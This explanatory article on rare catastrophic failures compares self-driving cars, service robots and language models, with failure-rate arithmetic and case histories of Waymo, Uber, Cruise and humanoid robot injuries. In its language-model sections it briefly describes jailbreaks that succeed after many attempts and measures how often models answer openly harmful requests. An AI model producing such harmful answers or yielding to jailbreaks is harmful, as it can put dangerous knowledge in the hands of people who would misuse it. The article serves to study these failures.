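# Rare catastrophic failures in self-driving cars, service robots and language models

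## Rare failures and the three kinds of system

A rare failure is a harmful behaviour so infrequent that ordinary testing is likely to miss it. Self-driving cars, service robots and language models all work well most of the time, so their safety depends largely on the small share of cases in which they fail badly, such as when a car drives at speed into a road crew, a robot falls on someone, or a chatbot gives a stranger working instructions for a poison. Engineers study these failures by investigating accidents, counting failures over very large amounts of use, running simulations, or extrapolating from milder events. Each method suits some systems better than others.

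### The three systems

A driverless car runs an automated driving system, software that does all the driving without help from anyone on board. The software takes data from cameras, radar and, in many designs, lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Many times a second, it identifies other road users, predicts where they will go and plans a path. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, is the leading operator of paid driverless rides in the United States. Millions of private cars have driver assistance instead. At Level 2 on the industry's scale, the system steers and sets the speed, but a human driver must watch the road throughout.

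Service robots work among people. They may carry meals, scrub floors or move bins around a warehouse. Humanoids, the newest kind, have two arms and often two legs so that they can work in places built for people. Older robots follow routines that engineers wrote. Many newer ones run a learned policy, a neural network that turns camera images and joint readings into movements after training on recorded demonstrations or by trial and error. Because no engineer wrote the rule behind a given movement, it is hard to predict from the code what the robot will do in a room it has never entered.

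A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. In a chatbot, a person reads the output. In an agent, the output can also operate tools that run code, send an email or delete a file, and this may happen without anyone checking the output first.

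### Failure, severity and exposure

Here, a failure is a behaviour that harms someone or could easily have done so, and its severity is the size of the harm. Exposure is the amount of use over which failures are counted, such as miles driven, hours operated or queries answered. The failure rate is the number of failures divided by exposure. This rate means little without knowing which severity of failure was counted, since a fleet can have a high rate of scraped bumpers and a low rate of deaths.

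American regulators collect the numerator of that fraction more carefully than the denominator. Under the *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, issued by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, named companies must report a crash if an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of it and it involved a death, a trip to hospital, an air bag deployment, a tow-away or enough property damage. They must report the most severe crashes within five days and the rest monthly, but they need not state how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. NHTSA therefore publishes only counts, and a company with more crashes than its rival may simply have driven many more miles. The counts are also biased, because a manufacturer whose cars send back detailed data learns of crashes that another manufacturer hears about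 only if a customer complains.

Tail risk is the part of total expected harm that comes from rare, severe cases. In every million hours of work, a fleet of robots might break a thousand plates at $10 each and injure one person at a cost of $1 million. The injury is one failure in 1,001, yet it accounts for 99 percent of the expected cost. A trial of 5,000 hours would probably show about five broken plates and no injury, so judging the robots by that trial would leave out nearly all of the expected cost.

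All of these quantities depend on where the system works. Its operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, places or tasks in which its makers mean it to operate. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) uses a definition from the engineering society SAE, which covers limits of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular road features. Guidance from the University of York adds that a car must detect when those conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state, either by handing control back to a human driver or by putting itself in a condition of minimum risk. This is called a fallback. An operator can also shrink the domain. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that Waymo did so in November 2026, when it stopped driving on all US freeways after California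 barred its cars from them.

Language models have no such natural boundary. A railway may intend its chatbot for questions about tickets, but the text box accepts anything.

### One in a million, a million times a day

Suppose that a language model has a one-in-a-million chance of some harmful behaviour on each query, and that it answers a million queries a day. The expected number of cases is 1,000,000 × 0.000001, or one a day on average. If the queries are independent, the probability of no cases on a given day is 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 0.37. The chance of at least one case that day is therefore about 63 percent, and the chance of two or more is about 26 percent. Over a week, the chance of at least one case is just over 99.9 percent.

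If each query fails with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *n* queries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same example but replaces this formula with *np*, which is accurate only when *np* is far below one. Here *np* would give a 100 percent chance of failure, when the true chance is 63 percent. The paper's conclusion that the model produces an average of one harmful output a day is still right.

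Now compare the test with the deployment. Evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out. A developer who tries 1,000 queries has about one chance in a thousand of seeing the one-in-a-million behaviour even once. At a billion queries a day, users would meet it about a thousand times before midnight. (How much a clean test does prove is a matter of confidence bounds, which have a section to themselves.)

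Cars accumulate exposure more slowly, but their total is now large. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses the state regulator's data to report 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. At that pace, a failure with a probability of one in a million per ride would happen about once every 20 days. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) cites unnamed sources for a plan to expand from roughly 4,000 cars to 20,000 by that date. At the same failure rate, that growth would produce about five times as many failures. The choice between a rate per ride and a rate per mile also matters, because nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger (Hubbard, 2026), and a pedestrian can be in front of an empty car as easily as an occupied one.

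Service robots are less widely deployed than self-driving cars or language models. An index by the AI company Anthropic found that robots can do three-quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs, mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive in only 0.3 percent of them. If a thousand robots each worked ten hours a day, a failure that occurs once in a million hours would take about 100 days to appear. A fleet that works so few hours exposes people to fewer failures, but this also makes the failure rate harder to estimate.

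### Where the rarity comes from

Two language models can both give harmful answers at an average rate of one in a million queries but differ in how that risk is distributed. In the first model, every query has the same one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. In the second, one query in a million produces a harmful answer every time, and the rest never do. Over a day of one million random queries, both models have a 63 percent chance of giving at least one harmful answer. But if someone finds a query that always works on the second model and posts it online, that model will fail for everyone who copies it, while the first model's risk barely changes.

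Jones and colleagues define the elicitation probability as the chance that a single response to a fixed query shows a given bad behaviour. This separates the risk due to the input from the randomness of the output, a distinction that is also useful for cars and robots. A failure can be rare because the situation is unusual, because the system produced an unlucky random output in an ordinary situation, or because it requires an input that only someone trying to cause a failure would choose.

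Flooding is a clear example of an unusual situation. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect in which a Waymo car on a higher-speed road may slow down but not stop when it detects a flooded lane that it may be unable to cross. Stillman, in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*, wrote that self-driving cars have also struggled with situations that human drivers commonly encounter, such as construction zones and school buses. Roadworks are unusual for any one car because they occupy a small share of its miles, but a fleet of thousands encounters them all the time.

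Isolating the unlucky output requires keeping the input fixed. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests, without trick wording, to five language models and sampled 10,000 answers to each. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, always took the most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests. Over 10,000 random samples, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. A second program judged the answers, and even rare errors matter at this scale. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, then by the formula above it would flag at least one answer to 63 percent of perfectly safe requests. It cannot have erred that often on every model, since Olmo-3-7B ended at 17.9 percent. Still, the exact percentages are less reliable than the finding that one answer is weak evidence about the next 9,999. The requests were also openly harmful,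 so the experiment does not measure the rate for everyday questions.

When people choose inputs to make a system fail, its failure rate also depends on who is trying, how hard, and what they have learned from earlier attempts. Anthropic describes a jailbreak (a prompt meant to get around a model's safety training) that fails thousands of times in an evaluation and then works after perhaps a million attempts in real use. People can also stage situations for cars and robots, with a misleading sign or an obstacle, but they have to be there to do it and can seldom repeat it a million times.

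The judgements here about which source of failure dominates in each system are based on how the systems work, not on measurements. Unusual situations are probably the main source for driverless cars, because the recall reports describe conditions on the road and few people gain anything from making a robotaxi crash. Service robots seem similar, but unlucky draws play a larger part, because small differences in grip, friction or footing can decide whether a movement succeeds, and some learned policies choose their movements partly at random. For language models, the main source depends on the harm. Deliberately chosen inputs probably dominate when the harm is dangerous knowledge reaching people who would misuse it. When an agent deletes the wrong files for a user who meant well, an unusual situation or an unlucky output is a more likely cause.

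### Common-cause failure

The 63 percent figure assumes that failures are independent, but copies of a system that run the same software can fail together. When one fault in that software makes many copies fail in the same situation, it is called a common-cause failure.

If 1,000 cars each have one chance in 1,000 of a certain failure on any day, and they fail independently, the fleet averages one failure a day, and a hundred days of testing will show about a hundred. If instead all the cars share a flaw, and a condition that occurs on one day in 1,000 triggers it in every car at once, the average is still one failure a day. But a hundred days of testing then have a 90 percent chance of showing no failures, and when the condition does occur, all 1,000 cars fail together. Testing more cars in the same city and the same weather barely helps, because they would all meet the condition on the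 same day.

Real fleets fall between these extremes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reported that all 3,871 of its freeway-capable driving systems had a defect that might, in certain circumstances, cause them to drive at speed into a freeway construction zone. The events came in clusters, with five in Phoenix on 19 April 2026 and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Only a handful of cars met the trigger on those days, but the others had the same defect and could have failed in the same conditions.

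Shared software also makes repair fast. Waymo updated the 3,871 cars between 16 and 29 June, and no one could retrain that many human drivers so quickly. The update did not fully solve the problem. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo said none involved a collision or injury. The resulting recall appears to cover the entire fleet, by then 4,488 vehicles.

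A language model is shared even more widely, since one set of trained weights may serve millions of people, so a prompt that works on it for one user is likely to work for others. Robots also share policies, but worn gears and loose cables affect one machine at a time, so more of their failures should be independent.

### The systems compared

| | Driverless car | Service robot | Language model |
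|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of exposure | Miles or rides | Hours of operation or tasks attempted | Queries, conversations or agent tasks |
| Who chooses the inputs | Mostly nobody: traffic, weather and roadworks supply them | Users set the task; the room and the people in it supply the rest | Users, some of whom want a failure; for agents, also whoever wrote the pages and files they read |
| Whom a failure harms, and how fast | Passengers and other road users, within seconds | People within reach, within seconds | Users or third parties; within seconds if an agent acts, up to months if a person acts on the text |
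| Whether stopping is safe | Usually, if the car can pull over | Usually on wheels; a biped without power falls | Often, but a refusal can itself do harm |
| Who must report failures | In the US, named manufacturers and operators, to NHTSA | In US workplaces, the employer, for severe injuries | In California, large developers, for the gravest incidents |
| How often the software changes | Several times a year, across a whole fleet | From hardly ever to every retraining of the policy | New models every few months; instructions and filters at any time |

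The row on stopping matters most for design, because a safe stop lets engineers accept a frequent nuisance to avoid a rare catastrophe. A driverless car that is unsure can slow down and pull over, but stopping in the wrong place is also a failure. On 8 July 2026 NHTSA wrote to developers about driverless cars that had driven into active emergency scenes or blocked the paths of ambulances and firefighters, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). A count of collisions would not include a car that stopped in front of a fire engine.

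A humanoid robot is harder to stop safely. It stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so an emergency switch that cuts the power makes the heavy machine fall onto whatever is beside it. A language model can always decline to answer, but a person who asks what to do about an overdose may lose critical time if it refuses. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records can also leave them in a worse state than if it had finished or never started.

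Frequent software changes make failure rates hard to estimate, because the data on past use may come from a version that no longer exists. An update can remove a failure, leave it in place or add a new one, and the miles driven before the update cannot be used to tell which happened. NHTSA is now examining that question in nearly 3,000 Waymo cars. Late in 2025, Waymo sent out an update meant to stop the cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. The Straits Times reported that most of the violations came after Waymo said the remedy was in place.

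## Investigated failures of self-driving cars

Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after an update meant to prevent this, and investigators could look for the reason in the cars' records. A driverless car logs its sensor data, the label its software gave each object, the movements it predicted and the path it took. An investigator can often tell from this log which layer of the system failed. Perception detects and labels objects, prediction estimates where they will go, and planning chooses the car's path. If these layers cannot handle a situation, the car can use its fallback or call on remote assistance, in which a person in an office answers the software's queries.

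In the United States, NHTSA can order a recall. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal agency, determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but cannot enforce them. Its investigations are slow. When it took up the school-bus cases, the self-driving safety expert Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The quickest detailed account is therefore often the recall report, which the manufacturer writes and files with NHTSA. In a software recall, the company sends an update to the cars without bringing them to a garage, sometimes weeks before it files the report.

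### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver at the wheel. The NTSB found that its sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, which was enough time to stop.

The software labelled the pedestrian as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and kept switching. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road, and never predicted that she would enter the car's path. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings.

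The software computed that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before braking hard, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and relied on the safety driver to act in an emergency. She was streaming a television show on her phone. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. Uber later removed the pause and left Volvo's braking on. By the time Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, its cars had done so little more driving that the absence of a second such death is almost no evidence of whether the changes worked.

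### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but struck her, and she ended up underneath it. Its software mistook the impact for a side collision. The car was programmed to leave traffic after such a collision, so it pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

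Few cars will ever be in a collision like the first one, but the car then dragged the person because its fallback was to pull over. Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions. Here it added serious injuries because the software did not recognize that a person was under the car.

Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after a similar collision. It estimated that, without the change, such a crash could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Hardly any test programmes cover enough miles to find a fault that rare.

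The case also shows that a company's own crash reports can be unreliable. Cruise's first report to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. California had suspended its driverless permits within weeks of the crash. General Motors gave up the robotaxi business in December 2024, so this repair was never tested for long on the road either.

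### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and drove away along its other side. NHTSA learned of the incident from a news report and opened an inquiry. It had no other case on file, but thought earlier ones were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

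Many more cases soon followed in Austin, Texas. The city's school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, in its 20 November letter to Waymo, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). In one, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

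NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. It had caused no such trouble until a software release in August 2025 changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes compute that it was in the way and drive on to clear the path. Perception had worked in these cases, since the car had slowed or stopped for the bus. The prediction was wrong, and planning acted on it.

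Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while examining a rise in such events, and the company sent out a software fix between 5 and 17 November. A week later Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defect investigations, asked in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether Waymo would file a recall. Waymo filed one on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles that already had the fix.

Five of the 19 violations in Austin came after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place. Some cars did not receive the updates until 17 November, which weakens the evidence that the repair failed. That delay is less likely to explain later violations. In early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses for four hours of tests with two cars. Two or three more violations followed, the district's transport director told School Transportation News, and by mid-January the total had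 reached 24.

One of the January cases had a different cause. On the morning of January 12, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus loading students on East Oltorf Street. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. While it waited for an answer, four human drivers passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, followed by a fifth human driver. Nobody was hurt.

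In this case the software had stopped correctly, but it was uncertain and asked a remote agent, whose answer sent it forward. The November update could not have prevented this, because it dealt only with the software's tendency to clear the way for a bus. Remote assistance is meant to protect against rare failures, but whenever a car asks for help, a person can also overrule it when it is already doing the right thing. The NTSB's preliminary account does not explain why the agent gave that answer.

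The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school, and Waymo refused. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after getting a ticket, but that Waymo paid its tickets on time and its cars kept passing buses. A fleet's driving changes only when its software or operating limits change. The NTSB added another violation, on 25 March, to its inquiry. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reported that the agency was also looking at Waymo cars that had driven past lowered railway barriers and the wrong way on a university campus.

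In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the update worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or police officer catches it.

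NHTSA states that most incidents came after the repair, but the Austin figures alone show the opposite, with 19 violations by 20 November and only about half a dozen reported from then until the end of March. NHTSA must therefore be counting many incidents that never led to a ticket in Austin. An unsigned blog post that links to the filing, Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), reports that the agency marked the totals as confidential. The faulty release was on the road for only about two months, and the period since the repair is much longer, so most of the incidents could fall after the repair even if the cars now pass buses less often. The later cases show that the repair did not end the behaviour, but the size of any reduction is still unknown.

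### Freeway construction zones

The thirteen incursions into freeway construction zones that led to Waymo's June 2026 recall had at least two causes. One car on 11 April and five in Phoenix on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs that their software did not recognise. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. According to the recall report filed with NHTSA, the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, their planning software prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of it, or both.

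So the April repair lasted about a month. It seems to have dealt mainly with closures that a car could learn of in advance, so it would not stop a car from steering into a closed lane to avoid something else. Elliot Slade, who rode through a construction zone in May, told CBS News in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* that the zone had signs and lights, with police in the distance, and that the car sped up.

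Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on a recall three weeks later. In the recall report it filed with NHTSA on 17 June, Waymo promised little more than better software and additional operating procedures. In the July version, it added that the new software would recognise construction zones more reliably, give them priority over other hazards, and slow the car whenever it might be inside one. Waymo also improved the response to emergency vehicles in these zones and made more remote assistance available to any car that still entered one. Freeway driving resumed from 25 June, four days before the last cars received the update.

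By the autumn, cars were again driving into closed lanes. On 5 November, three entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) reports that another car tried to pass highway patrol officers conducting a traffic break on Interstate 280 the next day. In a traffic break, patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them to clear the road ahead. Trying to pass one was a new kind of failure, because the June changes to emergency-vehicle behaviour applied only where the car detected that it might be in a construction zone.

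California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November and announced the order six days later. CBS News reported that the DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said the new incidents came after both an earlier restriction and corrective action. Before the cars can return to freeways, Waymo must provide evidence that they can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo said that the Route 101 encounters involved no collisions or injuries, and that it would continue freeway tests with specialists at the wheel.

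Waymo's own pause on freeway driving applies in every state, not only California. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* described the pause as still in force on 18 November, and Waymo had not said how long it would last. The company has a strong commercial reason to return, because airport trips depend heavily on freeways, as Koopman told The New York Times. The regulator will have to decide how varied a test to require. If the test covers only the kinds of closure that have already caused trouble, the cars could pass and still fail at the next kind, as happened between April and May.

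### Floods and stopped cars

An empty Waymo car revealed the flooding defect on 20 April 2026, when it detected water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going, according to the report to NHTSA. The car had perceived the water correctly, but its planning software chose the wrong response. That same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to bar its cars from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This interim remedy made the cars less likely to encounter floodwater but did not change the software to make them stop for it. The remedy does not seem to have been enough. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, CBS News reported.

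During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars became a hazard by stopping in the road. Waymo explained afterwards that its software can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm this. Lights were out across much of the city, and so many cars asked at once that the answers came late. One such request causes only a minor delay, but when a whole fleet depends on the same small group of people, a single event can overload them even though no car has a new fault. Waymo said it would give its cars information about regional outages so that they could act more decisively.

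A single stopped car can also obstruct an emergency response. On 1 March 2026, a driverless car blocked the street as an ambulance tried to reach the scene of a mass shooting in Austin, and the ambulance had to find another route. The Texas Tribune reported that a police officer got in and moved the car within two minutes of arriving. Emergency officials said the delay had not significantly affected the response. The remedy in this case was a procedure for first responders, whom Austin had trained to deal with unresponsive driverless cars. Four years earlier, an officer would have had no means of driving one away.

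### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a queued car and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV in front. The empty Waymo car was coming the other way at 17 mph. It braked, struck her with its front right corner and stopped almost immediately. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. A remote assistance agent called 911.

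Waymo said that the car had slowed to less than 6 mph by the time it touched the girl. Using its own model of an attentive human driver, the company estimated that a person in the same position would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both figures are right, the software reacted much faster than an attentive driver would have. But the comparison starts both drivers at 17 mph, so it covers only what happened after the girl came into view.

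On 28 January, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the car had shown appropriate caution before that, given that it was close to a school at drop-off time, with children about. The limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but the car was about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. The difference between 15 mph and the car's speed of 17 mph could have mattered. When a car brakes equally hard over the same distance, the square of its speed falls by the same amount. On Waymo's figures, the car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph, a fall of 17² − 6² = 253, which is more than 15² = 225. By those figures, a car that approached at 15 mph and braked just as hard from the same spot would have stopped before it reached her.

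That calculation, which assumes the car would have begun braking at the same point, shows that a car can react very quickly and still be driving too fast for a street full of children. It does not show that 17 mph was illegal or that most human drivers would have gone slower. A child emerging from between two vehicles is unusual, but a careful driver watches for it beside a school in the morning. If any layer failed, it was probably planning, in its choice of speed. Neither agency announced a finding in its preliminary documents, and both inquiries appear to be still open. Waymo has not issued a recall that would show what, if anything, it changed.

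### From cases to rates

Case reports are the best evidence of how a failure happens. Counting crashes would never have revealed that Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's tracking history each time it reclassified her, or that cars passed school buses' stop arms because of a behavior intended as a courtesy to the buses. Case reports also expose failed repairs, because if even one car enters a construction zone after a fix, that proves the fix was incomplete.

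Investigated failures are poor evidence of how often failures happen, partly because people find cases where they look for them. Austin has a camera on every school bus. A city without such cameras could have just as many school bus violations, and most could go undetected. Official counts also differ. For 2024, Austin's own records list two collisions involving self-driving cars, while The Texas Tribune found nearly two dozen in the federal data for the city.

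It is also unclear whether Waymo's cars were worse than people around school buses. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, and Waymo received 25 tickets between August and early March, well under 1 percent of the total. A fair comparison would need to account for how often Waymo cars and human drivers each encountered a stopped bus, and the tickets do not record the drivers who waited. Crash totals are also easy to misread without the number of miles driven. Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more of them on the road, but the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* found that crashes per million miles were falling.

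## Injuries and near misses with service and humanoid robots

The Los Angeles Times could compare Waymo's crashes with its mileage, but nobody can make a similar comparison for service robots because the companies that run them seldom publish their hours of operation. Much of what the public knows about robot accidents comes from phone videos, local newspapers and families seeking compensation. These sources are limited, but they show several ways a robot can hurt someone. They also show that many accidents blamed on artificial intelligence involved a scripted robot, which plays back stored movements, or a teleoperated one, which a person steers from a distance.

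### Robots that perform for crowds

Most of the injuries from humanoid robots in recent news reports happened at shows in China, where malls, museums and parks have robots dance or do martial arts. A dance is usually a stored sequence of joint positions, which the robot plays back while a balance controller makes small corrections to keep it upright. The software may not check for people, in which case the robot kicks along the same path even if a child is in the way.

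On 21 March 2026, a humanoid robot dancing in Shaanxi province swung its arm into a young boy's face. NDTV's *Dancing Robot Slaps Child In Face At Public Show In China* (2026) tentatively identified the robot as a G1, a 35 kg model from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree Robotics, and reported that it continued its programmed routine as handlers pulled it away. According to World Journal's *宇樹機器人在陝西表演暴走 搧男童一巴掌後繼續跳舞*, the robot kept moving for more than ten seconds before someone shut it off. NDTV described a cordoned-off area, while World Journal reported no safety railing. Both relied on video from social media, so it is unclear how the boy got within reach.

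That same month, a humanoid robot injured a boy in a mall in Linyi, Shandong province, despite a barrier. Staff had put a cordon around four performing robots and repeatedly warned people to keep back, but children climbed over it to touch them. One robot, in the middle of a martial arts sequence, hit the boy with its leg. Hu (2026), in *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？*, quotes the rental company's explanation that the robot could not break off its movements in time once it had received the command. If that is right, an operator could see the boy coming and still be unable to prevent the blow. Any other robot running the same software would have the same limitation, which makes this a possible common-cause failure.

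In the worst of the reported injuries, a remotely controlled Unitree robot kicked a five-year-old girl at a science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei province, on 12 November 2025. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches in her face. Her mother, who watched the museum's camera footage several times, told Yicai that the girl was standing still when the robot approached under a staff member's control, took two steps forward, raised a leg and spun (*5岁女童被机器人踢掉4颗牙、面部缝3针，家属索赔15万元*, 2026). The museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot incorrectly, according to City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her* (2026).

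A Unitree robot kicked out four of a five-year-old girl's teeth, China News Weekly reported in *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026). A museum official cited in the article said the person responsible for noticing the child was still in training. The magazine also reported that there was no barrier or cordon and that nobody was assigned to watch the crowd. Local officials told reporters that the robot was rehearsing a show that had not yet opened to the public, according to Yangcheng Evening News's *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应* (2026), but a kindergarten class was standing around it. The museum opened the exhibit a month later and was still putting on robot shows in August 2026.

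The cause is less clear in two other cases. In June 2026, a humanoid at an amusement park in Urumqi kicked a boy in the abdomen during a martial arts show with no solid barrier. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm from AI, lists the robot as "likely" a G1 and the exact cause as not established. In Chengdu in February 2026, a robot about 1.6 metres tall left its preset path, moved towards the crowd and knocked over an elderly spectator, who was bruised. A slip, a bad command or a drift in the robot's estimate of its own position could each have caused this, and identifying which would require the robot's logs.

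Zhou Di, an engineer whom Hu interviewed, said that many shows run the robots at full force and range of movement for spectacle. He also warned against relying on the robots to avoid people, because children run about unpredictably and a crowd can block the sensors. He recommended solid barriers when robots kick or swing their arms, and an emergency stop close to the operator. A solid barrier beyond the reach of the robots' legs would probably have prevented the injuries in Xiangyang and Urumqi, whatever software the robots were running.

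### A balance controller with nothing to stand on

In July 2025, a Unitree H1, a humanoid robot about 180 cm tall and weighing 47 kg, began to thrash while hanging from a small crane. It knocked over equipment and brought the crane down. Its handler, Cix Liv, posted the video. Dynamic Business quotes his later explanation that his team "ran a full body policy while the feet weren’t touching the ground".

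When a standing robot tips forward, it can press its toes into the floor or take a step. The floor pushes back, the tilt shrinks, and the controller reduces its correction. A hanging robot that makes the same movement has no floor to push against, so its body swings, the tilt remains or grows, and the controller responds with a larger correction, many times a second. Dynamic Business describes a similar feedback loop, though the evidence is Liv's short explanation and the video, not a published log.

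The word "policy" suggests a learned controller, probably trained in simulation. If that training never included hanging in the air, there was no reason to expect the robot to move sensibly while suspended. Of these cases, the H1 incident is therefore the most likely to be a failure of a learned policy, although a person caused it by switching the policy on outside the conditions it was built for. Liv's remedy was "Don’t do that", which works only as long as everyone remembers. Having the software check for pressure under the feet before it starts to balance would be more dependable.

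Nobody was injured in the July event, but the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* describes technicians narrowly escaping injury. This account comes from the OECD's online monitor of AI incidents, which uses software to write its summaries. The July event is easy to confuse with one that May, when a different H1 thrashed while hanging from a crane in a Chinese factory, as VnExpress' *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* reports. Liv's explanation applies only to his own robot, the one in the July event.

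In a Russian electronics shop, a humanoid robot kicked and punched after a customer pushed it, and several employees had to restrain it and switch it off, according to OECD's *Humanoid Robot Attacks Customer in Russian Electronics Store* (2026). The apparent aggression could have come from a controller stepping and throwing out the robot's arms to regain balance, a stored fighting routine, or a person having fun with a remote control, and video alone cannot establish which.

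### Why an emergency stop can injure

An emergency stop usually cuts the power to a machine's motors. On an industrial arm, brakes then lock the joints, and the arm stays roughly where it was. A two-legged humanoid would fall, because it needs its motors to balance. To stand still, it must keep its center of mass over the area enclosed by its feet, which shrinks to a single sole when it lifts one foot. Locking the joints mid-step would not help, because a rigid robot can still tip over.

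If a 1.8-metre robot falls stiffly, like a uniform rod pivoting at its feet, its head hits the floor at roughly √(3 × 9.81 × 1.8), or 7.3 metres per second (16 mph). From a starting lean of five degrees, the fall takes about 1.3 seconds. A real robot will often crumple at the knees and land more slowly. Even so, a small child might not try to move away, and anyone standing next to the robot would have little time to do so.

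The alternative is a controlled stop, in which the robot puts both feet down and lowers its body before cutting the power. This takes longer and works only if the sensors, motors and balance software are still working. They seem to have been working in Shaanxi, so a controlled stop could have ended the dance without dropping the robot on anyone. For the H1 on the crane, a controlled stop would have relied on the same balance software that was causing the thrashing. Cutting the power was the better choice because the crane was holding the robot up. A humanoid therefore needs both kinds of stop, and a way of choosing between them that does not depend on the software that may have failed.

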